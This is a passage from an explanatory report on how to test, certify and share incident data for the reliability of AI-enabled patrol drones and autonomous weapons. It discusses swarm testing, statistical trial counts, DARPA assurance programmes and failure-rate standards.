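If each patrol drone can be searching, tracking, attacking or returning home, two drones have 16 combinations of states and 20 drones have more than a trillion (4^20). Testers can choose a few dozen combinations that together cover every pair of drones in every pair of states. These tests would probably expose a fault in which two drones raise each other's scores for a covered lorry, but could miss a fault that requires three drones.

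A system can also fail even when each of its parts works well. Richard and colleagues describe separate AI agents that plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them. They also cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of these, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs of the same system.

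A standard for groups would therefore have to require repeated runs. Suppose the number of wrong strikes in a simulated mission has a standard deviation of two, so it typically differs from the average by about that much. To show that an update reduces the average by half a strike per mission, testers would need about 200 runs of each version, at the same confidence and chance of success as before. They should also report the worst run, because an average does not show whether errors cluster.

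### Open and closed research

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) addresses the problem of untested scenes. Its hypothesis, set out on DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* page, is that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when an AI system will and will not show a capability. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote on the programme's first year, Shafto said there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the company won a $3.7 million contract to build AIQ's evaluation toolkit. The title suggests that this work concerns large general-purpose models, so its results may not transfer directly to a small vehicle classifier.

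DARPA's *CLARA* describes another programme, which aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, software that draws conclusions by logical rules and can prove them. DARPA (2026) expected it to begin on 22 June. A patrol drone built this way might come with a proof that it never attacks a vehicle marked with a red cross. The drone would still need a learned component to see the cross, so the proof would protect the vehicle only if that component recognised it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, participants have to produce open-source software, so outsiders should be able to check the method.

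In 2021, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published a short guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems, and researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, an open method for building a safety case for a learned component. Both help engineers structure an argument, but neither supplies failure rates for a weapon. No public NATO study appears to supply them either, though NATO's research organisation restricts some of its reports.

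Academic work has mostly been about principles. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) searched five databases for research from 2013 to 2023 on trust in autonomous weapons and narrowed 10,354 results to 45 relevant papers. They class 26 works as position papers and only seven as applications, one of which models the reliability of a military drone under attack.

Researchers without access to classified data can do much of the missing work. They can use public aerial pictures of ordinary traffic to test monitors on subjects left out of training, compare methods of carrying over evidence, and measure how often volunteers misidentify vehicles. They can also simulate groups of drones and publish the code. They cannot establish the failure rate of a fielded weapon or learn which decoys an enemy has ready. It would be sensible for these researchers to develop and criticise the methods,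 and for testers with security clearance to apply them to real weapons.

### Sharing incident data

Wrong strikes are rare in trials, so armies could learn a lot from one another's incidents. They could also benefit from pooling ordinary test results. An army with 150 failure-free flights can claim a failure rate below about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Two allies that pooled 150 such flights each could claim a rate below about 1 per cent, provided they flew the same version of the system in similar conditions.

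That requires a common record of the software version, the conditions, what the drone attacked, what it should have done and how the army discovered the error. The record must also include the number of flights without an incident, because five wrong strikes in 100 flights is a much higher error rate than five in 10,000. The National Academies committee wanted AI-enabled platforms to record their sensor data in a form that developers can use for retraining. It cited self-driving cars that save data when the AI's output differs from the driver's action. The patrol drone has no driver, but it could save every scene in which its score came close to the attack threshold.

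Civil aviation shows how to get people to report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. It removes names before sharing reports, and the regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. A military version would need the same exception, because a wrong strike may be a war crime and a confidential safety report must not replace a legal investigation.

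There appears to be no scheme for sharing information about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Allies could exchange the cause of each incident in broad terms, such as "low sun" or "false navigation signal", and share the images that a classifier got wrong only with a few engineers who have security clearance. An ally could use even the broad descriptions to decide which conditions to test next.

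### One standard or many

Some people think a single reliability standard is the wrong aim. A gun that shoots down drones over an empty base, a patrol drone near a town and an unarmed scout do different amounts of harm when they fail. A single threshold would be too strict for the scout or too lax for the patrol drone. The Department of Defense's task-based certification fits this view, because testers choose measures for each task and the standards can change as the technology does. Richard and colleagues also find that existing evidence can support narrow claims about an agentic system in a stated role, but not broad claims about the whole system.

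A common method for measuring reliability can allow different thresholds. Every army could define a trial, a failure and a new version in the same way, and report its confidence level in the same way, while each government sets the acceptable failure rate for each mission. Safety standards for military equipment and aircraft software already require more work where a failure would do more harm. Without a common method, two armies could both report a failure rate of 1 in 100 when one counted flights and the other counted pictures.

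Trials can show that a drone meets a reliability standard only if the permitted failure rate is high enough to measure. Suppose a government accepts an average of one wrongful death per 1,000 flights. In the desert, where a wrong strike might kill one person, the limit is one wrong strike per 1,000 flights, and the army needs about 3,000 flights without one to show that the drone meets it. Near a town, where a wrong strike might kill ten, the limit is one per 10,000 flights, and the army needs about 30,000. Few armies could fly that many realistic trials before the software changed. A common standard would therefore need a rule for limits that trials cannot verify, such as requiring a smaller warhead or keeping the drone away from the town.
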